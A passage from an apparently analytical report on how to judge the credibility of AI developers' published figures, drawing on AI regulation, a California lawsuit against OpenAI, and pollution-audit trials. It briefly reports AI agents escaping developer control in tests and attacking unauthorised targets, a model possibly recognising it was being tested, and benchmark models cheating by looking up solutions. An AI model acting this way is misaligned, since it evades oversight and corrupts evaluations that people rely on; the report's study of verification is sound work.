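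This accuracy rule covers what a provider tells the Commission, not what it tells the public. If a company exaggerated a benchmark score in a launch post, Article 91 would matter only if the Commission asked about the score and the company repeated the false number. Compute figures are more likely to come under the rule, because providers have to document compute and the legal threshold depends on it. A small error would probably fall within the 30% margin the Commission allows, but a company that reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when its records showed 2 × 10²⁵ could not rely on that margin.

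The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks, but not to publish the test results. No fine for a false compute or safety figure appears to have been made public.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

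SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, that could in one incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An inflated mathematics score is therefore outside the rule. The 0% figure for Astra's attacks on unauthorised targets might be covered if OpenAI used it to argue that the risk of such an attack was low, but a court would have to decide whether the figure was material.

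The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's mistake in its survey of 16 employees, where it counted a missing answer as a negative one, would probably qualify if a court accepted that the mistake was honest. Its statement that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", when the estimate was 1.97, is a harder case. It was literally true, but the law also covers misleading statements.

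Under SB 53, large developers releasing a new frontier model must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require them to publish a training compute total or ordinary benchmark scores.

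New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. The attorney general can sue a large developer for making false statements or failing to submit required reports. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. The requirement concerns process, so a company can meet it with an audit that never examines a particular figure. How much the audits improve accuracy will depend on whether auditors have to rerun tests (roughly AAL-2) or only confirm that the company followed its procedures (roughly AAL-1).

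Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern outside certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as first written, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. That would have rewarded developers for submitting to outside checks, but it could also have led them to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill was designed to make a developer's individual figures more accurate.

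### The White House accord

In the voluntary accord of September 2026, leading AI companies publicly agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders investigate and report, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor and giving it very limited access.

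| Measure | Accuracy, publication or process? | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy of answers to the Commission; process | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Accuracy of statements about catastrophic risk; publication; process | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Accuracy, publication and process | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
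| Illinois SB 315 | Process, with audits from 2028 | Set by the state |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Process: voluntary certification | Loss of legal protection |
| California AB 1405 (as introduced) | Process: registration of auditors | Falls on auditors, not developers |
| White House accord | Process: voluntary audits | None in law |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most important case so far relies on older and more general laws. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

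The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, the state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The second claim alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, repayment of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Because $2,500 is far below the $1 million maximum under SB 53, the total will depend heavily on how many violations the court counts.

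The alleged deception is mostly about assurances, not numbers. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A win for the state would show that general safety promises can be legally risky, but it wouldn't necessarily settle whether a company is liable for a test score that is too low.

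OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 occasions on which agents had escaped its control in tests, according to the complaint. This doesn't mean that there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is more believable as a minimum because it damages OpenAI, but it covers only the escapes OpenAI noticed. Bonta argues that the true extent is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

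OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has also opened an investigation into AI companies, but it hasn't announced any finding about a published figure.

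## What do other industries show about self-reported figures and their auditors?

The best evidence comes from pollution control, where researchers have compared reported figures with independent measurements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. Most of the false reports disappeared when the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors and a second team checked the auditors' work.

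### Factories that report their own pollution

Factories in the United States report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions in these reports with concentrations measured by EPA monitors. Firms had reported large drops, but the monitors didn't always show similar ones.

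They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large sets of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the share beginning with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, didn't fit this pattern, which suggests that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates. Neither test proves that any one plant lied, because a monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby and heavy rounding can distort the digits.

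Benford's law also can't detect uniform underreporting. If every factory reported exactly half of its true emissions, the digits would fit as well as before, because multiplying all the numbers by the same factor doesn't change the pattern. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that the totals from 7,684 facilities in areas with declared flood disasters fit the law, and concluded that this validates the data. That conclusion is too strong, both because of this limitation and because the totals combine all of a facility's chemicals, which could hide a problem with lead alone.

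The digit test is of little use for AI. Benchmark scores usually run from 0 to 100, which is too narrow a range for the law to apply, and developers publish too few compute totals. Comparing reported figures with outside measurements would be much more useful. This works for pollution because smoke can be measured outside the factory, but no instrument outside a data centre can count the operations in one training run.

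Two other checks apply better to AI developers' figures. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management* divides the mercury that American coal plants reported by a measure of the plants' activity to get a rate that can be compared between plants. Calculating the chip utilisation implied by DeepSeek-V3's figures is the same kind of check. The EPA concentrates its data checks on facilities that report the largest releases or the largest changes from the year before. A rater with little time could likewise check the fall from 48% to 0% in OpenAI's hacking test before checking a 2-point change on a mathematics benchmark.

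Reporting can also improve without more audits. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that lead reports became more accurate after the EPA tightened its rules in 2001, although the chance of an audit and the expected penalties had apparently fallen. They suggest that plants had invested in meeting the new rule's specific requirements, and that the public had become more aware of lead's dangers. If the first explanation is right, the EU's requirement that AI providers document how they estimate compute could improve the estimates even if nobody inspects most of them. But this study also relied on Benford's law, so it could have missed uniform understatement.

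Fuel figures for European cars can be accurate and still mislead. The official figures come from a laboratory test in which every car follows the same pattern of speeds, and most cars use more fuel on the road. A buyer can still use the figures to compare two cars if the gap is similar for both, but not to predict a fuel bill. Similarly, benchmark scores from a common harness can help a customer compare AI models, but not predict how often a model will misbehave in use. Drivers find out their real fuel use at the pump, but a customer can rarely measure a model's real rate of misbehavior.

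### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

Gujarat has required outside audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

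*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system hardly worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported some measurements they hadn't taken.

The researchers sent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits, to check the auditors' readings. For particles in smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 59% over the limit and 19% in that narrow band. Auditors had apparently invented readings low enough to be legal but not low enough to attract attention.

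A rater could look for the same pattern in AI. If many developers reported compute just below the EU threshold and few reported it just above, that would be a reason for suspicion. But one figure near the threshold shows very little, and developers have so far published too few totals to check for the pattern.

### The Gujarat trial

The colleges took these measurements at plants under the old system, near the end of a two-year trial. The researchers and the regulator had randomly assigned about half of the trial's 473 plants to a new four-part system and left the rest under the old one.

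1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

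The following shares, calculated from the trial's estimates, cover all the pollutants near the end of the second year.

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-checks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. But 39% of auditors' readings for particles in smoke were still in the suspicious band just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

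Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). Within the same firm, auditors' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The same comparison using the gap between audits and back-checks points in the same direction, but it has less data and isn't statistically significant. The terms of the work seem to have mattered more than the firm's character in determining whether it reported honestly. An AI evaluator's good reputation therefore doesn't guarantee honest reporting if its next contract lets the developer choose the tests and approve the report.

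#### Which part made the difference

The trial can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks the readings. If nobody checks, a plant can bribe an auditor who receives a fixed fee.

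The evidence for two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the rise. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at one of their plants under the old system also reported more accurately at the others, presumably because they now thought a check was possible there too.

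#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants. The reduction was clear for water but not for air, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system increased the estimate. Capping the highest 1% of all readings reduces it to 0.11.

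The share of plants' readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, which gave plants slightly above them less reason to clean up. The threat of punishment was credible because the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. More accurate reports changed what plants did because the reports could lead to penalties. AI developers don't yet face a comparable risk, since no regulator is known to have fined one for a false figure.

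In 2015, Gujarat adopted parts of the new system across the state. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. The new rules also require the auditors' work to be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The trial tested the full package, including accuracy pay, so its 80% figure may not apply to the statewide version.

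### Which parts would work for AI

Back-checks are the easiest part to copy for benchmark scores and safety tests. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests. In a back-check, a second team would rerun a sample of the auditor's tests. This is in one respect easier than checking a factory, because pollution changes from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for both teams to test.

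Even infrequent back-checks can deter an auditor who cheats often. If a second team repeats each result with a probability of 20%, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of ten falsified results, but only a 20% chance of catching the falsified result if there is just one. An AI audit may depend on just a few important results, so back-checking all of them would be safer than checking a random sample.

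Compute figures are much harder to back-check, because the training run is over by the time the auditor arrives and a second auditor would mostly read the same logs as the first. If the developer had altered the logs, both auditors would get the same wrong total.

Paying auditors for accuracy also requires a good measurement to compare their results with. The auditors and colleges in Gujarat used the same standard procedures, so a large and consistent gap was a sign of bad work. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results because one is better at eliciting a model's capabilities. Paying them to agree could discourage an evaluator from trying a new method that would reveal more of those capabilities.

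Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. The trial used 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified for the same kind of work. Specialised AI evaluation is concentrated in a handful of non-profits and government institutes, according to Brundage and colleagues, and many of them cover only one kind of risk. A test of biological weapons knowledge might have only two or three qualified candidates. Even then, having a regulator or an independent body choose the auditor would prevent the developer from picking the most lenient one.

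A regulator also backed Gujarat's auditors, and plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the trial submitted none in a given year, some claiming the rules didn't apply to them. AI evaluators, by contrast, usually get access only when a developer invites them.

### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

A company that issues bonds often pays the agency that rates them, which gives the agency a reason to be generous. In a 2011 study summarised by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang looked for signs of this in one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments made by bundling loans together. One team at the agency focused on business, and another monitored existing ratings. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

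Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the idea that money biases ratings, but a difference between two agencies doesn't show which one was wrong. Griffin and Tang's result is stronger evidence on that point because later downgrades provided a test.

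Researchers could use both designs on AI evaluations. They could compare results for the same model from evaluators with and without business ties to its developer, and see whether the gap grows with the amount of money involved. They could also check which evaluators made assessments that later incidents contradicted. So far there are probably too few pairs of evaluations for either study to detect a bias unless it is very large.

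In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay them in advance. An agency that has already been paid can't lose its fee by giving a low rating, but it can still lose the issuer's next job. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues don't think making an AI auditor's fee independent of the result is enough.

### Who could pay for AI audits

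Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having developers pay their auditors, each of which has a plausible advantage and a likely drawback. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they call for urgent research on the question and hope for progress by the end of 2026.

| Who pays | Advantage | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care about losses they insure, not about every published figure, and some exclude AI harms |
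| A fund run by a regulator | It is the closest option to the Gujarat trial | It needs legal authority and money, and a government may favour its own country's developers |
| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work | They rely on the figures | Each would prefer that others pay for an audit from which all of them benefit |
| All developers, through a levy | A small levy could pay for many more audits | Developers might control the body that spends the money |
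| A combination | The auditor depends less on any one payer | Readers may find it hard to tell who has influence |

A regulator's fund is the best-supported way to pay auditors, but the evidence comes from one trial in another industry, which tested the fund together with other changes. Insurers may be a more practical source of money where they already cover AI risks. They would have little reason to pay for checks on a mathematics score or a compute total, though, so a rating for those figures would need other funding.

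Another safeguard is to limit how much an auditor earns from one client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five leading AI developers, each paying the same amount, would get 20% of its fees from each and exceed both limits. It would need other clients, or the limit for auditors of AI developers would have to be higher.

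Changing who pays the evaluator doesn't help much if the developer still decides who gets access. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but still depends on them for access. The Gujarat trial removed both kinds of dependence, since a plant could neither withhold the fee nor choose another auditor.

### Grades for sources and for evidence

Investors and intelligence services already use scales to grade how reliable information is. The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, a group of financial institutions, has a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for the data that banks and investors use to estimate the emissions they finance. Emissions that a company reports get a 1 if an outside party has verified them and a 2 if not. Rough estimates from a company's revenue or assets get the worst scores.

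This distinction would be useful for AI, where a reader often can't tell whether anyone but the developer has checked a number. But every audited reading under Gujarat's old system would have counted as verified, even though the auditors overstated compliance by 29 points. A "verified" grade should also depend on who chose and paid the verifier, and whether the verifier measured anything.

The Admiralty code, which intelligence services use, separately grades a source's past reliability from A to F and the credibility of each report from 1 to 6. F and 6 mean that nobody can judge, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence that something is false.

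For AI figures, the two grades would often differ. A developer with a poor record might publish a score for an open-weight model, and the score would deserve a high grade if three outside teams had reproduced it. A developer with a good record might publish a figure from its internal logs that no outsider can check. With a single grade, readers would trust the first figure too little or the second too much. The source grade also needs care, because the same audit firms in Gujarat reported differently depending on who had hired them.

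The Indian state of Maharashtra rates the factories themselves, giving large plants one to five stars based on government measurements of the particles they emit, according to J-PAL. Pilot results suggest that a public rating made a plant more likely to receive a notice on which the regulator could take legal action. The stars describe how much a plant pollutes, so they are closer to an AI safety scorecard than to a credibility rating. One advantage over most such scorecards is that the stars are based on measurements the plant didn't report itself.

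## How could a credibility rating for each figure be designed?

Nobody appears to publish a full credibility rating for single figures, but most of the parts exist in AI evaluation, environmental science and financial regulation. This illustrative design combines those parts, and nobody has tested it as a whole. For each figure, a rater would record the claim and publish two results. The verification step shows how far anyone has checked the figure, and the 90% error band gives a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

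### What goes into the record

The rater first has to establish exactly what the developer is claiming, because headlines often don't specify it. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". Evaluation Cards specifies this claim at five levels: the MATH family of tests, the collection published by Artificial Analysis, the benchmark MATH-500, its advanced-mathematics part, and accuracy as the metric. A reader with only the headline could easily compare the 0.994 with a score on a different part of MATH.

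| Field | What the rater writes down | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The number, its unit and the model version | Applying a score to another version |
| Definition | What the number counts | Comparing compute totals that cover different training stages |
| Setup | Harness, settings, number of runs, and how the developer chose which result to publish | Mistaking a better harness or a lucky run for a better model |
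| Source | Who measured it, who published it, and any business ties between them | Treating a paid evaluator as disinterested |
| Date | When the test took place, and any later changes | Using a figure after the model or benchmark has changed |
| Evidence | Logs, outside runs and audits, with links | Relying on a check that nobody can find |

The setup field needs a lot of detail for a test in which a model acts over many steps. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an outsider needs to reproduce such a run: the version of the test environment, the task specification, the agent's configuration, the settings that control how the model selects words, and the random seed. Even these aren't enough if the developer hosts the model and changes it without notice.

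### The verification step

| Step | Requirement | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The developer published the figure without enough detail to repeat the measurement | Anything |
| Documented | A competent outsider could repeat the measurement from the record | The developer may have invented the number or picked its best run |
| Consistent | An indirect estimate gives a compatible value, using at least one input the developer doesn't control | Any error smaller than the uncertainty of the estimate |
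| Re-run | Someone independent repeated the measurement and got a compatible result | The test may be faulty, or the product may differ from the tested version |
| Audited | An independent party traced the figure to the developer's internal records | The records may be false, or the problem may lie outside the audit's scope |

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale to rate how well developers have engineered AI agents. It rates each of 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that would otherwise never end, from 0 to 3. It separately grades the evidence for each rating, from documentation (lowest) to independent testing (highest). Most of the team works for an AI company, and they haven't yet validated the resulting levels.

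The order of the steps is only a rough guide to their strength. An exact re-run of a small model's training can be better evidence than an audit of logs that the developer wrote. The rater should therefore list every step a figure has passed and use the highest as its label.

A check should improve a figure's rating only if it confirms the figure. Epoch AI re-ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond and got 55%, where Anthropic had claimed 65%. A rater that recorded only that a re-run had taken place would give the 65% a better label even though the re-run didn't confirm it. The rater should instead label the figure "disputed" and show both values.

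Some figures are calculated from others, such as a compute total obtained by multiplying parameters by tokens. In *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992) estimated the economic value of wetlands from data of very uneven quality. They gave each input a quality code and set rules for deriving the result's code from them. A simple rule for AI figures would be to rate a calculated figure no higher than its lowest-rated input.

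#### Can developers game it?

The "documented" step is the easiest to game, because a developer can fill every field with text that only looks complete. A rater that counted completed fields would reward this, so it would be better to ask someone uninvolved to set up the test using only the record, and to award the step if they succeed. This would cost much less than a re-run, because they wouldn't need to run the whole test.

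Keeping some checks secret until they are over would also make gaming harder, but secrecy can have side effects. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. When the benchmarks' questions and scoring weights were private, the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. Dave and colleagues treat their simulation as a source of hypotheses, so this result is a reason to watch for side effects but isn't evidence about real developers.

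### Why the error band stays separate

Costanza and colleagues use the example of a marksman whose rifle has a faulty sight. The shots land close together but far from the bullseye, so a single number for their quality would leave out either the tight grouping or the poor aim. Costanza and colleagues therefore report both an estimate's spread and a grade for the reliability of the process that produced it. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes the same notation in its guidance on uncertainty.

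An AI rater could combine the two results by scoring each from 0 to 10 and multiplying them. An audited figure with a wide band might get 10 × 3 = 30, and an unchecked figure with a narrow band might get 3 × 10 = 30. A reader who saw only the 30 couldn't tell whether the figure needed a more precise measurement, like the first, or somebody to check it, like the second.

Similarly, the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) says that providers of ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, should rate the three areas separately. Providers that combine the ratings anyway should disclose the weights.

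The band and the step do depend on each other in one way. The band for an unchecked figure rests on the assumption that the developer behaved as developers usually have in past comparisons. If the developer made the number up, the true value could be far outside the band. The step shows readers how heavily they are relying on that assumption.

#### The objection about false precision

A range looks scientific even if the rater guessed both endpoints. Caban looked at several widely used benchmarks for AI agents and found that nobody had assessed the validity of their scoring in a form his model could use. He argues for saying so rather than making up a number. Raza and colleagues similarly mark a quality "N/A" if they have no suitable test for it, so that nobody mistakes a missing measurement for a bad result.

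A credibility rater therefore needs to be able to publish "no band". This would probably be the right result for the 0% OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra's attacks on unauthorised targets. If OpenAI gave the number of runs, the rater could calculate how much of that figure might be luck. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often Astra recognised that it was being tested, and that could matter far more than luck.

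### How a track record changes the band

If a developer's past figures have turned out to be too high, a rater should expect the next one to be a little high too. But a few comparisons can be misleading, so the rater needs a way to avoid overreacting to them.

One standard method starts with a prior, which is an assumption about the bias before the rater has seen any data. Suppose the rater assumes that scores are as likely to be too low as too high, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The seven self-reported GPQA Diamond scores were then 1.1 points too high on average, with a standard error of 1.0. The method combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

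estimated bias = 1.1 × 2² / (2² + 1.0²) ≈ 0.9 points

remaining uncertainty = √(1 / (1/2² + 1/1.0²)) ≈ 0.9 points

The best estimate is therefore that published scores on this benchmark are about 0.9 points too high, give or take 0.9. This is the measured bias of 1.1 points, adjusted slightly towards zero. It is still quite plausible that there is no bias.

Suppose a developer reports 90% on GPQA Diamond for a new model and nobody has re-run the test. Subtracting the estimated bias gives 89.1%. The rater has to allow for both the uncertainty about the bias and the spread of the seven models' gaps (a standard deviation of about 1 point). The 90% band extends about 2.2 points either way (1.645 × √(0.9² + 1.0²)), from 86.9% to 91.3%.

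The same method can estimate each developer's bias separately, but one comparison is weak evidence. Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points above Epoch's, with a standard error of 2.8. Starting from the same prior, this gives an estimated bias of 0.9 points, give or take 1.6. If Meta's scores averaged 2.8 points above Epoch's over 16 such comparisons, the estimate would be 2.5, give or take 0.7. The rater would then have good reason to lower Meta's scores before using them.

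The prior greatly affects the estimate when data is scarce. A rater who began with a standard deviation of 0.5 points instead of 2 would estimate a bias of only 0.2 from the seven scores. Raters should publish their priors so that readers who disagree can redo the calculation.

A track record also applies only to figures of the same kind. The seven GPQA scores can't be used to judge results that depend on a special harness, where the gap for Astra was 37 points. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the error to watch for is a score that is too low. This is one reason to keep a record for each type of figure, not just for each company, much as the Admiralty code grades a report separately from its source.

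### Three figures, rated

| | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | DeepSeek-V3's training compute | Anthropic's research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | 99.9% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from DeepSeek's inputs | "Less than a factor of 2" |
| Definition | Best score at any effort setting | Main training stage only | Current pace of AI progress divided by the earlier pace |
| Setup | Harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | Mostly confidential |
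| Source and date | OpenAI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, 2024 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Evidence | ARC Prize's own runs at six settings | Chip hours; a model anyone can download | METR's review of internal data |
| **Verification step** | **Re-run** | **Consistent** | **Audited** |
| **90% band** | **97% to 100%** | **1.6 × 10²⁴ to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP** | **About 1.6 to 2.7** |

#### The benchmark score

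Astra's 99.9% gets a good rating on both counts. ARC Prize reproduced it with a harness of this type, and even the lowest-scoring effort setting gave 96.7%, so another tester who used the highest-scoring setting would be unlikely to get less than 97%.

This rating applies only to the full claim, including the harness, because the Standard harness gives 62.7%, which is far outside the band. If a newspaper printed "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" with the rating but without the harness, readers would be worse off than with no rating, because they would trust the wrong comparison more. The rating should therefore always appear with the figure's definition.

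#### The compute total

DeepSeek-V3's compute total only just qualifies as "consistent". The hardware and architecture formulas agree at a plausible utilisation rate, but the parameter count is the only V3-specific input that outsiders can check.

The band allows for an error of a factor of two in either direction, which is about the largest difference usually found between the two formulas. Epoch AI uses a factor of three for its best label, which would give a band of 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both bands lie below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the choice between them wouldn't matter to someone interested only in the threshold. Neither band covers the other computation that the EU counts towards the threshold.

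When a developer gives less detail, the rater should list each assumption behind the band. For example, OpenAI said that training ImageGPT, one of its older models, took the equivalent of one V100 processor running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch calculated a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation and a 16-bit number format, which was usual for a large company in 2020. At 50% utilisation, the total would have been two-thirds higher. If OpenAI later published the real utilisation, a reader with the list could correct the estimate.

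#### The "below threshold" result

Anthropic's statement about its research has the highest verification step of the three but is the least useful for answering its intended question. The band starts from METR's figure of 1.97 and uses the uncertainty of its benchmark estimate, so the true value was about equally likely to be above or below 2.

For any claim that a result is below a threshold, the rater should publish both the band and the probability that the claim is true. "Audited, about 50% likely to be below the threshold" would have informed readers much better than Anthropic's wording did.

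The band doesn't cover disagreements about what to measure. Toby Ord's estimate of 1.4 is outside it because he adjusts for the size of training runs. A rater could list his version separately, with its own definition, but shouldn't widen one band to cover both.

Few safety results have had this much outside scrutiny. A typical low score on a test of dangerous capabilities would be at the "asserted" or "documented" step, and any band around it should extend much further up than down. Until someone has collected many pairs of results like Anthropic's and METR's on RE-Bench, raters will often have to report "no band".

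### How many figures should a rater re-check?

A rater can't re-run everything, so it has to check a sample. If 5% of figures are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one wrong figure is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance first exceeds 95% at 59 checks.

| Share of figures that are wrong | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

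These numbers apply to a large pool of figures. If a developer has published only 100 figures and five are wrong, 45 checks are enough. The numbers also apply only if a check always exposes a wrong figure. If a re-run catches only half of the wrong figures, the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 119.

The table also shows that if a rater checks 59 random figures and finds no errors, the true error rate could still easily be 4%.

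Errors can be rarer than any of the rates in the table. *OWE-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark of long engineering tasks whose creators reviewed all 2,912 attempts by 14 models. They set eight scores to zero because the models had broken the rules, in six cases by looking up a public solution to a design task. That is 0.27% of attempts, and a random sample would have needed about 900 of them for a 95% chance of including even one. The corrections lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 percentage points. Because these cases involved models cheating rather than developers misreporting, the 0.27% isn't an estimate of developers' error rate. But the example shows why a rater should record the size of each error as well as the number of errors.

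#### The 2% rule

Raza and colleagues propose that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of the submissions to their framework. If ten out of 100 submissions were false and the evaluator picked two at random, the chance of picking at least one false one would be

1 − (90/100 × 89/99) ≈ 19%.

So even if a tenth of the submissions were false, the evaluator would find none of the false ones four times out of five. At the 20% rate of back-checks in the Gujarat pollution trial, the evaluator would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

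The proposal aims to cover each organisation at least once per cycle and favours submissions with scores close to certain safety limits for the remaining re-runs, rather than using a simple random draw. With 20 organisations, re-running 2% of submissions would be enough to cover them all only if there were at least 1,000 submissions in the cycle.

Favouring scores near the limits when choosing which submissions to re-run is sensible, but it means a developer can lower its chance of a re-run by telling a bigger lie. For example, a system gets the lowest safety rating at an unsafe-action rate of 20%. A developer whose system had a true rate of 25% would be quite likely to face a re-run if it reported 19%, but less likely if it reported 5%. Some of the checks therefore have to be random.

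The proposal also has strengths that the 19% doesn't reflect. Each submission is a whole profile of a system, so one re-run tests many scores. Another evaluator reviews each submission before it enters the comparison pool. Raza and colleagues also acknowledge that re-runs cover only a sample. If a tenth of the submissions were false in every cycle, the chance of finding at least one would grow to about 65% within five cycles.

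A better rule would base the number of checks on the error rate they are meant to detect, not on a percentage of submissions. The rater would re-check every figure that an important decision depends on, such as a result just below a safety threshold, and add about 59 random checks a year across the industry. Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $19,000 and $26,000, so 59 similar checks would cost $1.1–1.5 million. Most would probably be cheaper, since a test such as a set of 198 multiple-choice questions takes far less computation. Re-checking wouldn't work for the compute used to train large models, because repeating the training would be too expensive.

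### How to test the rating itself

A rater who publishes 90% bands is making a prediction that others can check. When better evidence appears, about 90% of the verified values should fall inside their bands. If only 70% do, the bands are too narrow, and if all do, the bands are probably too wide.

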